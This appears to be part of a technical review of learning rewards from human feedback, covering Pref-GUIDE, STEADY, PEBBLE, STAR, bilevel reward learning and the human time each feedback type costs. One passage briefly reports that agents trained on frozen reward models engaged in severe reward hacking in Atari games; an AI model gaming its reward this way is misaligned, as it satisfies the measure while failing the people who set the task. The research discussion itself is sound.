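Each score belongs to a clip of three images and the agent's actions. The method takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and pairs every clip with every other, giving 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. GUIDE's scale runs from −1 to 1, so the margin is 0.1.

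Here is one window with invented scores for the search robot.

| Seconds | What the robot does | Score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Walks to the sofa | 0.12 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.0 | Walks to the sofa | 0.16 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | Reaches for the cushion | 0.31 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.0 | Lifts the cushion | 0.52 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.5 | Looks underneath | 0.58 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3.0 | Looks underneath | 0.60 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
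| 3.5 | Puts the cushion back | 0.44 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.0 | Turns away | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4.5 | Circles the table | −0.10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 5.0 | Circles the table | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each comparison appears in two rows, so the 45 pairs consist of 38 wins and 7 ties. If the owner had been stricter that day and scored every moment 0.3 lower, all 45 results would be the same.

A gradual drift disappears in much the same way. If the owner's standard rises by one point, half the scale, over ten minutes, it rises by only about 0.008 in five seconds. That is far below the margin for a tie, so the drift rarely decides a comparison.

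The method then moves the window forward by one score and repeats the procedure. It uses the resulting comparisons to train a separate Bradley–Terry reward model for each person. Ji and Chen call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual.

The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, adds a step to deal with differences between people. For each pair of clips, all 50 reward models predict which clip is better. The people themselves don't vote, and most of them never saw the two clips. A model contributes 1 if it predicts a higher reward for the first clip, 0 if it predicts a higher reward for the second, and 0.5 if the predicted rewards are nearly equal. The label is the average of these values. If 35 models rate the first clip higher, 10 rate the clips nearly equal and 5 rate the second higher, the label is (35 + 10 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.8. A final reward model learns from these labels.

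### Results on GUIDE's three tasks

Ji and Chen kept training the agents after GUIDE's live phase without anyone watching, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other tasks. They reported separate results for all 50 people and for the 15 with the best cognitive test scores.

With the top 15, the individual version did significantly better than GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Apparently, comparisons derived from a poor set of scores can be worse than the scores themselves, at least on some tasks.

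The voting version did best on every task, with both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, its agents also beat those trained with the hand-written formula, whose performance Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. More people's agents reached any given level of performance with voting than with GUIDE or the individual version.

Using the top 15, Ji and Chen also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Performance dropped noticeably when they compared scores across the whole session instead of within short windows, and when they removed the margin for ties. In the voting version, labels that recorded only which clip won the majority did worse than labels that recorded the majority's size. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons did better than voting in Bowling but worse on the two harder tasks.

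The test without windows is the best evidence that the timing of scores matters, because it used the same people and the same scores. But it doesn't establish that drift in the observer's standard was the reason. Episodes in the treasure hunt last at most 15 seconds, so two clips from the same five seconds usually come from the same maze, with the agent in nearly the same place, while clips from different minutes usually don't. The higher score may then go to the easier situation, as with the search robot that starts at the sofa one day and at the door the next. Short windows would remove this problem even if there were no drift.

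### What the 45 pairs can and cannot add

Ten scores determine all 45 pairwise comparisons, so converting the scores to comparisons adds no information. Any benefit must come from discarding misleading information, such as drift in the level of the scores.

Pref-GUIDE also uses each of the ten scores in nine comparisons, so one wrong score can affect all nine. Suppose the owner's hand slips at 3.0 seconds and the pointer records −0.60 instead of 0.60. Regression then has one wrong score out of ten, while Pref-GUIDE has nine wrong comparisons out of 45, or a fifth, because that clip now loses to all the others. The margin for ties doesn't prevent this, because it protects only against small slips. If a person judged the 45 pairs separately, the mistakes would be separate too, and some would cancel out.

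Sliding the window doesn't add much new information either, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten scores. Ten minutes contain about 1,200 scores, which form about 10,800 different pairs close enough to fall in the same window, but each pair of adjacent scores appears in nine windows.

Comparing moments half a second apart also makes the method sensitive to reaction time. If someone reacts half a second more slowly than GUIDE's fixed shift allows for, every score in the window is a reaction to the previous clip. In the example, the high score for looking underneath the cushion would go to a later moment, when the robot may already be putting the cushion back.

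Turning scores into comparisons discards the overall level of the scores and the size of each difference, both of which can be useful. Five excellent seconds and five terrible seconds produce the same number of winners, so the reward model must infer which were better from chains of overlapping windows and from similarities between clips. A score of 0.60 against −0.35 also gets the same label as 0.31 against 0.16. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how much better one trajectory was than another. Robots learned better from the slider than from plain choices, both in simulations and in a user study, although people found plain choices slightly easier to give.

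Voting's success is harder to attribute to comparisons. GUIDE's network learned from one person's scores, while the voting labels drew on 50 people, and averaging many noisy judgments usually helps whatever form they take. A fair test would average 50 of GUIDE's regression networks and compare the result with 50 voting models. Ji and Chen did not run this test, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from using comparisons and how much from combining many people's judgments.

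They attribute the similar results for the top 15 and for all 50 to voting, which they think dilutes the noise from less consistent observers. Their vote counts give this only limited support. The top 15, who make up 30% of the observers, cast 29.9% to 31.0% of the winning votes, depending on the task, and the bottom 15 cast 29.0% to 30.0%. So models trained on the lowest-scoring people's feedback sided with the majority almost as often as the others did. A simpler explanation is that the published procedure has 50 models vote, and if it did so for both groups, both trained on nearly the same judgments.

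Reusing GUIDE's recordings made the comparison with GUIDE cleaner, because both methods started from the same scores and agents. It also means the improvement has been shown on only one set of observers and three tasks. Ji and Chen used the same window and tie margin for everyone, and suggest that a short warm-up could fit both to each person.

The study's biggest gap is that nobody made any comparisons. An experimenter could show the same observers pairs of clips from their own sessions and ask which was better. If their answers agreed with the converted scores, the conversion would be an easy substitute for real comparisons. If their answers were more consistent than the converted scores, that would favour asking people to compare.

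### Other ways to steady the scores

Yu and colleagues tried to improve scores without comparing clips. Their method, STEADY, sorts scores into a good group and a bad group. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, then adds each new score to whichever group keeps the two groups furthest apart. It gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group than to scores near the other group.

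They trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. A run could score between −50 and 14 points.

| Feedback used for training | Average points below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good/bad answers | 4.22 |
| Scores above 5 count as good, the rest as bad | 4.99 |
| Raw scores, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores above the average of a 20-score window count as good, the rest as bad | 6.07 |

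A 0-to-10 scale can therefore be useful even when the rater's standard shifts, and with suitable processing it taught the robot more than good/bad answers did. The last row is also relevant to Pref-GUIDE, because it shows that judging each score against its neighbours, which should remove drift, did no better than leaving the scores alone, even though Yu and colleagues had tried window sizes from 1 to 200. One likely reason is that some scores in a run of good moves always fall below the run's average, and TAMER then learns that those moves were bad. Pref-GUIDE avoids the worst of this because losing a comparison doesn't make a clip bad in absolute terms.

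Another approach is to help people score consistently from the start. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier trajectories with the scores the user gave them. Users can revise the old scores and skip trajectories that are hard to judge. In a very small test, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. But users need time to look at the earlier trajectories, so this works for scoring recorded trajectories and not for scoring an agent as it moves.

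### Direct tests of scores against comparisons

Ji and Chen assume that comparisons are the more reliable form of feedback. Few studies have tested this with real people. White and colleagues had 20 people each train a simulated robot in two 30-minute sessions, in random order. In one session, participants marked single clips as good or bad, and in the other they chose the better of two clips.

On the two tasks with a measurable result, each with seven participants, ratings did about as well as comparisons or better. Both methods worked on a third task, a backflip. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally. In one task, one person's ratings produced an agent that did very badly, while every other agent ended with a positive reward.

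This result is useful for choosing between ratings and comparisons, but it doesn't show that a single rating is as reliable as a single comparison. People gave more ratings than comparisons in the same half hour, so the number of ratings may have made up for their noise. They also judged recorded clips, so reaction delay wasn't a factor.

Experiments with programs in place of human raters mostly give the same result. Kharyal and colleagues compared their rating method, R4, with three methods that learn from comparisons, on six simulated robot tasks. R4 matched or beat all three when each rating was counted as equal to one comparison. However, the program's ratings followed the true reward exactly, so this is weak evidence about human raters.

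Like Pref-GUIDE, R4 uses only the order of the grades. It picks one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises the model for ranks that don't match the grades. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is the average squared error, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. In the study with eight people, R4 learned faster from the same ratings than White and colleagues' older method, which pushes all clips with the same grade towards the same total reward. The result suggests that the order of people's ratings is more dependable than their exact values, which supports part of Ji and Chen's case.

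Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback on ten tasks, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. Other kinds of feedback matched or surpassed comparisons across the tasks. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both agreed less with the true reward. The noise was random and didn't drift, so the experiment couldn't test the advantage that Ji and Chen claim for comparisons.

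In theory, whether comparisons help depends on what one assumes about people. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) study a simple setting in which the agent takes one action and the person judges it at once. They assume that a person's ratings are distorted but still in the right order on average. In their main example, an action with a true reward r gets an average rating of r². Rewards of 0 and 0.1 then get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, a difference easily lost in noise.

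With this distortion, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks no faster than

$$\frac{1}{n^{1/4}}$$

where n is the number of ratings. Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings. With comparisons that follow the undistorted Bradley–Terry model, the shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of n, so halving it takes only four times as many.

But this advantage comes from assuming that only the ratings are distorted. Ji and colleagues also analysed a choice between two actions in which the same distortion affects both kinds of feedback. They proved that

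$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

where the two n's are the numbers of judgments needed to find the better action, and σ² measures the noise in the ratings. The average ratings lie between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5, which is already half the scale, ratings need less than a sixteenth as many judgments. Ratings lose their guaranteed advantage only when σ is above 2, or twice the whole scale.

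Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons succeed in practice because people probably make them with less bias. That may be true when someone looks at two clips side by side, but Pref-GUIDE derives its comparisons from scores, so they retain any distortion and noise in those scores. The theory assumes that distortion stays constant over time, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from removing drift.

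## Why does training become unstable when the policy and the reward model change together?

When people compare clips during training, the reward model changes as they answer. The same search by the robot can then receive a high reward in the morning and a low one in the afternoon.

The reward model is trained on comparisons of the policy's behaviour, and the policy is trained on the resulting reward, so each keeps changing what the other has to learn. Suppose a robot's owner at first prefers any clip in which it lifts a sofa cushion to one in which it circles the table. The reward model gives +1 for lifting a cushion, and soon the robot lifts cushions all the time and drops them on the floor. The owner sees this in the next clips and prefers other behaviour, so after the next refit lifting a cushion earns −0.5. The robot then starts opening drawers instead. The owner has compared hardly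 any clips of drawers, so the reward for opening them is mostly a guess until the next refit.

Training is unstable if performance rises and falls instead of improving steadily, or if runs with the same settings end with very different results. Christiano and colleagues found that training simulated robots was less stable with learned rewards than with the true reward, but they didn't measure how much of the difference came from changes in the learned reward. Even a fixed learned reward is wrong in places, and that alone could make training less stable.

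### A problem inside a problem

The reward model shapes the policy, the policy produces the clips, and the clips determine how well the reward model fits. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, write this as a two-level optimisation problem. If w stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers and θ for the policy's, the problem is

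$$\min_w\ L(w, \theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\max_\theta\ J(\theta, w)$$

The lower-level objective, J, is the total reward a policy earns under the reward model w, plus a bonus for acting randomly. The policy that maximizes J is θ*(w). The upper-level objective, L, is the average Bradley–Terry penalty on comparisons of clips produced by θ*(w).

A change in w affects L in two ways. It changes the predictions for the existing clips, and it changes the policy and therefore which clips there are. The full slope of L has a term for each:

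$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dw}$$

Most methods alternate between refitting the reward model and training the policy. Each refit follows only the first term, as if the robot would have produced the same clips under any reward. The update therefore doesn't account for the robot moving to the drawers when cushions are penalised. *PARL* (2023) calls neglecting the clips' dependence on the reward a major gap in existing algorithms. Alternating methods adjust to the new behaviour only after the robot has shown it and someone has judged it.

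### Old rewards in stored experience

Off-policy algorithms have a more mechanical problem. They store transitions (a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation) collected by earlier versions of the policy, and train repeatedly on samples from this store. This greatly reduces the practice needed, but each stored reward comes from the reward model in use at the time and can be out of date once that model changes.

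Take a transition in which the robot lifts the cushion and the search ends, so no later reward matters. Half the stored copies carry the old reward of +1 and half the new one of −0.5. The algorithm looks for the value estimate Q with the smallest average squared error,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(Q - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(Q + 0.5)^2$$

which is Q = 0.25. This matches neither reward, and it has the wrong sign. If the robot's other options are worth about zero, it will keep lifting cushions although the current reward model penalises it. With a share p of old copies, the estimate is 1.5p − 0.5, so it stays positive until fewer than a third of the copies are old.

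A robot that keeps lifting cushions also keeps adding copies with the new reward. A change from a penalty to a positive reward, such as from −0.5 to +1, can be harder to correct. The robot has already learned to avoid cushions, so it adds few new copies, and the outdated penalty can persist for a long time.

Errors also spread to earlier steps, because the value of each step includes the value of what follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.75 at every step adds up to 75.

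### Discarding old experience

On-policy algorithms avoid the mixture because they collect a batch with the current policy, score it with the current reward model, update the policy and then discard the batch. Christiano and colleagues chose such algorithms because they expected them to cope better with a changing reward. They based the choice on reasoning and earlier successes with similar problems, as their experiments included no off-policy algorithm for comparison.

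A fresh batch doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. A robot that has become almost certain to lift cushions rarely tries anything else, so it may not discover that drawers now earn more. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the bonus for random behaviour in their robot experiments for this reason. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on the first comparisons for 200 passes before the policy began to learn, because the policy might otherwise have learned bad habits from a nearly random reward and been unable to unlearn them. Both precautions are sensible, but the paper gives no measurements of either one's effect.

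The main drawback of on-policy learning is that it needs much more interaction with the environment, which matters a lot for a real robot. It can also take more of the raters' time if the policy improves so slowly that most of their comparisons are of poor behaviour.

### PEBBLE relabels the stored experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps the old experience but rescores every stored transition whenever the reward model changes. In the cushion example, all copies then have a reward of −0.5, and the value estimate moves towards −0.5 instead of 0.25. Rescoring takes some computation but no human time. It requires a reward model that can score any stored step. A person's real-time scores can't be recomputed this way when their standard shifts.

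PEBBLE also lets the agent practise before anyone gives feedback, rewarding it for reaching situations far from those it has already seen. The first clips then show varied movements instead of random twitching, which makes them easier to compare.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling and the practice stage on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. A program answered 1,400 comparisons, and they ran each version of the method ten times. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding the practice stage made learning faster and raised the final performance further. They report these results as learning curves and don't quantify the gains. The test covers one task, but relabelling changes only the stored rewards, so the result is direct evidence that outdated rewards harm off-policy learning.

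The comparison with on-policy learning is less clear. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons did as well as the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of the method of Christiano and colleagues never matched its true-reward counterpart, even with 2,100 comparisons. But that version also lacked PEBBLE's practice stage and used a different way of selecting comparisons.

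*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the same group, removed these differences by giving both methods the practice stage and having both choose questions by disagreement. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with its biggest advantage on tasks with a robot arm. So storing experience is workable as long as the rewards are up to date. This doesn't prove that PEBBLE is more stable, because its underlying algorithm also learns more from each hour of practice. Both methods often did badly when the program gave wrong answers, which relabelling can't correct.

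In PEBBLE, a one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons made by the researchers, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 900.

### When to ask

Relabelling keeps the policy up to date with the reward model, but the reward model also has to be updated as the policy changes. How quickly that happens depends partly on when people answer questions.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons at a falling rate during training, a schedule they called label annealing. The rate roughly halves each time the number of training steps doubles, so the second hour gets about as many comparisons as the third and fourth combined. Early comparisons help prevent a bad start, and later ones cover situations that the agent reaches only once it has some skill.

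Their results are only weak evidence that the schedule matters. Progress on the one-legged robot was irregular, which they attributed to a contractor who hadn't followed the usual schedule. But the curve shows a single run, so it could have been irregular anyway.

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE with constant, falling and rising schedules for the number of questions per session, keeping the total number of questions the same. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first session and the rising one halved it. Over ten runs, neither gave a big gain over the constant schedule in most environments.

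Label annealing is thus a reasonable precaution with little measured benefit, at least for an algorithm that relabels its experience. It may matter more for an on-policy algorithm without a practice stage, the kind Christiano and colleagues used it with. All three schedules in B-Pref kept collecting comparisons during training, so their similar results don't imply that one could collect all the comparisons at the start.

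### Which behaviour to ask about

An off-policy method can draw comparisons from any stored behaviour, including behaviour the policy no longer produces. If the robot has stopped circling the table, comparing two ways to circle it may improve the reward model a little, but it won't help the robot search the drawers. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why choosing comparisons by disagreement often does no better than choosing them at random.

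In the first demonstration of the problem, a point had to cross a square as quickly as possible, and PEBBLE was limited to eight questions. Whether PEBBLE selected clips at random or by disagreement, they usually came from places the current policy no longer visited.

To address this, they asked only about recent behaviour. On most tasks they chose clips at random from the latest 10 trajectories, whereas PEBBLE used a pool of 100. Adding only this change to PEBBLE improved performance considerably on three locomotion tasks. Performance fell when they instead drew 20% or 50% of the questions from all stored trajectories.

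The full method also takes half of the policy's training experience from recent trajectories, and it cuts each compared clip into many shorter ones to give the reward model more training examples. A program made the comparisons, and each result is an average over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | Full method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
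| Cheetah-like robot, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

The gain for the two-legged robot is large. On the drawer task, success varied by more than 40 percentage points between runs, so a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The humanoid robot did better than with PEBBLE but still barely learned the task.

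Hu and colleagues also give a simple bound to explain why accuracy on current behaviour matters. If the learned reward is wrong by ε on average for what the policy does now, and the value estimates add an error of α, then the average error in the values is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma} + \alpha$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow into a value error of 1. Comparisons of current behaviour reduce the reward error where it most affects the policy.

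However, this bound only covers how well the learner can evaluate its present behaviour, not whether an action the policy never takes would be better. An agent stuck in endless Pong rallies could have accurate values for rallies and still never learn to score. Asking about recent behaviour therefore works only if the policy keeps trying new actions.

Hu and colleagues compared how well agents performed after a given number of preference comparisons. They didn't test whether their method made performance fluctuate less, and on several tasks its results varied between runs about as much as PEBBLE's did.

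### Making the reward model steadier

When a reward model is trained on few comparisons, a single new answer can change its predictions a lot. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reduces these swings by also training the reward model to predict an internal description of the next situation from the current situation and action. This second task needs no human labels, so the model can train on every stored transition.

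This helps because actions with similar results get similar internal descriptions, and a single linear layer turns each description into a reward. If the owner dislikes a clip in which a cushion lands on the floor, the reward for dropping a blanket should fall too. A standard reward model might treat the two actions as unrelated until someone compared clips of blankets.

The gains on locomotion tasks were large with 50 comparisons made by a program. The figures below are percentages of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training.

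| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 21% | 66% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 38% | 65% |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | 35% | 63% |

The same version failed on tasks with a robot arm. Successive observations were so similar that the model could predict the next one by giving every situation the same description, which is useless for judging behaviour. A second version avoided this because it also had to distinguish the true next situation from others. With 2,500 comparisons, it raised the score on a button-pressing task from 37% to 49%.

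Metcalf and colleagues then measured how far the target moves by recording the predicted reward for each stored transition after every refit and calculating how much it varied. With few comparisons, the rewards varied less when the model had learned the dynamics. With 500 or more, there was little difference.

Yet with 500 comparisons, the four-legged robot's score still rose from 56% to 110% when the researchers added learned dynamics. The rewards changed about as much with learned dynamics as without, so most of the gain probably came from a better reward rather than a steadier one. The researchers say that steadiness only partly explains the improvement.

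### STAR restrains both parts

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces unstable learning to two kinds of overconfidence, one of which is in the reward model. When a rater prefers clip A to clip B, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as A's predicted reward rises above B's, however large the gap becomes. A network trained on only a hundred comparisons may therefore predict large differences in reward from little evidence.

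STAR softens the labels. It treats the chosen clip as the better one with probability 1 − ε instead of 1, and the penalty is then smallest at a gap of

$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is lowest at a gap of about 2.2 and rises if the gap widens further. Under the assumption Christiano and colleagues used, that some answers are random, widening the gap keeps lowering the penalty.

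The other kind of overconfidence is in the value estimates. An off-policy algorithm usually estimates the value of a situation from the action the policy would take there. The policy tends to choose actions with high estimates, and some estimates are high only by mistake, especially for actions the agent has never tried. These errors then spread to the estimates for earlier steps.

STAR trains a second, more cautious value function that uses only recorded actions. It combines their values as

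$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{Q/\beta}\right]$$

where β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the average value and a very small one gives the highest. Suppose the store contains two actions equally often, with values of 1 and 3, and the ordinary estimate for an untried action is 8. With β = 1, the cautious value is about 2.4, and the untried action has no influence on it. STAR then penalises the policy for moving away from actions that the cautious function rates highly.

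On six tasks with 100 to 4,000 comparisons made by a program, STAR reached 94% of the performance of a standard agent trained on the true reward, compared with 53% for PEBBLE and 70% for Meta-Reward-Net, the best earlier method. Meta-Reward-Net takes the accuracy of the value function into account when it updates the reward model. On the three tasks with a robot arm, STAR matched the true-reward agent, while PEBBLE reached 36% of that agent's performance.

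These are among the largest gains for any of the remedies, but they are little evidence that STAR helps with a changing reward. STAR also did 29.7% better than earlier methods in offline experiments, which used a fixed set of comparisons from real people, so much of its benefit must come from correcting errors that don't depend on the reward changing. Softened labels don't protect against every error. Lee and colleagues found in the B-Pref experiments that label smoothing, a similar technique, didn't help against wrong answers.

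### What the two-level methods guarantee

None of these remedies calculates the missing second term. That requires computing how the best policy would change if the reward changed slightly. *PARL* does this with second derivatives of the policy's objective, which are impractical to compute for large networks. It proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates, and reports better results than existing methods on simulated robot control.

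Saxena and colleagues use the bonus for randomness to avoid the second derivatives. With this bonus, the ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ sets the size of the bonus. The change in the policy can therefore be calculated from the change in the values. The algorithm can estimate the change in the values much as it estimates the values themselves, by adding up how each future reward would change.

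The average squared slope of L provably falls towards zero in proportion to 1/T, apart from errors caused by the networks' limits. Halving the target error takes about twice as many reward updates and four times as much data. The best earlier guarantee for methods of this kind required about eight times as much data for the same improvement.

A slope of zero means that no small change to the reward model would reduce L, but the reward model could still be far from the best one. The proof also assumes that policy training always gets close to the best policy for the current reward, and that this policy shifts smoothly when the reward shifts. Saxena and colleagues point out that without the second condition, the policy may jump from one solution to another. This happens when a small fall in the reward for cushions sends the robot to the drawers, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the cases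 where instability is most likely.

L itself also has a problem. Suppose the search robot can either open the drawers, with a true reward of 3, or circle the table, with a true reward of 1. With τ = 1, the policy's choice depends on the learned gap between the two rewards. The robot opens the drawers in 88% of its runs if the learned gap matches the true gap of 2, and in 73% if the learned gap is 1. When both clips in a pair show the same behaviour, the rater is equally likely to choose either one, and the average penalty is 0.69.

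| Learned gap | Runs with drawers | Pairs that show both behaviours | Average penalty on those pairs | Average penalty on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the true gap) | 88% | 21% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The true gap gives the best predictions for pairs that show both behaviours. But L is lower with the smaller gap, because the robot then behaves badly more often and more of the pairs are easy to judge. An alternating method, which ignores the gap's effect on the policy, would fit the true gap. A two-level method that minimised L exactly would understate the gap and produce a worse policy.

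In this example, the term that alternating methods leave out does harm. The example is small and its bonus for randomness is large, so the effect may be weaker in practice. Still, it suggests that the upper level should measure how good the behaviour is as well as how predictable the comparisons are. Metcalf and colleagues raise a related worry about Meta-Reward-Net, writing that it needs further study to make sure the policy can't bias what the reward model learns.

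### Freezing the reward model

Freezing the reward model is the simplest way to keep the target from moving. The policy then trains on a single reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and its stored experience does not go out of date. However, the reward model's errors are never corrected. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, frozen reward models led to severe reward hacking in three Atari games, even though the comparisons used to train them covered a whole successful run.

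Metcalf and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated robots. They trained a reward model and a policy together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

For the two-legged robot, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the one that had learned alongside the reward model. For the four-legged robot, reward models with learned dynamics produced a new policy that did better than the old one with more than 200 comparisons and equally well with 200. Without learned dynamics, the new policy did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons.

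This is the closest these studies come to measuring how much a changing reward model harms training, and the effect isn't consistent. The better results with a frozen model may also have another cause. The new policy trained from its first step on the finished reward, learned from all the rater's answers, while the old policy had to start with a reward based on only the earliest answers. The old policy may have done worse because that early reward was poorly informed, not because the reward kept changing.

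Many experiments freeze the reward model partway through because the comparisons run out before training ends. The policy may then stop improving rather than collapse. On the four-legged robot tasks, Hu and colleagues' agents at first learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, but stopped improving once the feedback ended. When the program gave more comparisons and continued until the end of training, the agents often learned faster than with the true reward, and on one running task they finished with a higher score. The extra comparisons may explain part of the improvement.

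A cleaner test of whether a changing reward model causes instability would be to fit several reward models to the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. One policy would train on a single model, and another would switch between models. Since the models would share the same data and have similar accuracy, the switching would be the likely cause if the second policy learned less steadily.

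## What does each kind of feedback cost in human time?

Comparisons take more human time as people answer more questions. Real-time scores take more when the agent is slower to learn, because somebody has to watch it. The table breaks down human time in this way for three experiments: the Atari games of Christiano and colleagues, the Bowling sessions of Warnell and colleagues, and the treasure hunt of Zhang and colleagues.

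| | Comparisons: Christiano and colleagues | Scores: Warnell and colleagues | Scores: Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 3 to 5 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| Number of judgments | 5,500 | about 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| Total time spent judging | about 5 hours | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time a person must watch live | none | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Length of the training run | about a day | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
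| Agent's own experience | about 926 hours of play | 15 minutes of play | 20 minutes of training |

The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, which would take 926 hours to watch at the clips' speed of 15 steps per second. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the raters saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience. The simulated robots needed fewer comparisons, and some needed only half an hour of human time.

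The scoring sessions appear to take far less human time, but these experiments used different tasks, and none tried both kinds of feedback on the same task. The sessions were also short because the agents learned quickly.

### How long a person would have to watch

Suppose an agent needs N steps of watched practice at r steps per second, or else n comparisons that take s seconds each. The human time is then

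$$T_{\text{scores}} = \frac{N}{r} \qquad T_{\text{comparisons}} = n\,s$$

The second formula doesn't contain N. Once the reward model can score behaviour without human help, the agent can train a thousand times longer with no additional human time.

The Bowling agent took about 20 steps per second, so its 15-minute session came to 18,000 steps. It could learn from so few because it only had to predict the trainer's next score and had already learned to compress screen images. Warnell and colleagues estimated that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs around 10 million steps. Watching those at 20 steps per second would take about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks.

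Five hours of comparisons take as much human time as watching 5 × 3,600 × 20 = 360,000 steps. Below that number of steps, watching takes less time. The threshold depends on the task, since an easy task may need only a few hundred comparisons.

Live scoring also limits the agent to a speed that a person can follow. The Atari agents played 16 copies of the game at once and got through 50 million steps in about a day, nearly 40 times faster than normal play and too fast for anyone to score live. In GUIDE, the network that takes over from the observer could avoid this limit, but nobody corrects its mistakes.

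### Why the clips last one or two seconds

Raters need a moment to understand what they are looking at, however short the clip. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing two short clips took hardly longer than comparing two still images. For longer clips, the time grew roughly in line with their length.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pair of clips takes three seconds to judge if each clip lasts 1.5 seconds or less, and twice the length of one clip if they are longer. A pair of 1.5-second clips then takes no longer to judge than a pair of 0.1-second clips, but shows 15 times as much behaviour. A pair of six-second clips takes 12 seconds, enough time to judge four of the shorter pairs.

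The long pair gives the reward model more information than one short pair would, because more happens in a longer clip and the rater has more context. But it still produces only one answer for many frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike. That is why longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which judging time had begun to grow with length, 1.5 seconds in the example.

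Christiano and colleagues tested single frames only on the simulated robots, where they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those researchers in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long on average.

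### Costs outside the hours of judging

Comparisons save human time without reducing how long the agent has to run. In the Atari experiments, a simulator supplied the 926 hours of play. A real robot that needs 10 million steps at 20 per second has to run for 139 hours, and someone has to replace the sofa cushions between searches. Deep TAMER ran on ordinary hardware and needed no simulator during its sessions, although its image network was trained beforehand on simulated random play.

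Raters can also spend a lot of time waiting. Because the rate of questions fell during training, only about a quarter of the Atari questions were due in the second half of the run, a little over an hour of work spread over 12 hours. Contractors booked slots in a shared spreadsheet, and when the server ran out of clips, they were told to wait a minute and refresh the page. They also worked at uneven rates. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this bunched the comparisons around certain stages of the agent's behaviour, which may be one reason the agent often learned less from human answers than from a program's answers.

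With a fixed set of comparisons, raters can work whenever they like, and the team can shut down the labelling software afterwards. If the comparisons are refreshed during training, the software has to run for as long as training does. Real-time scoring needs simpler software, but it has to record exactly when each score arrives.

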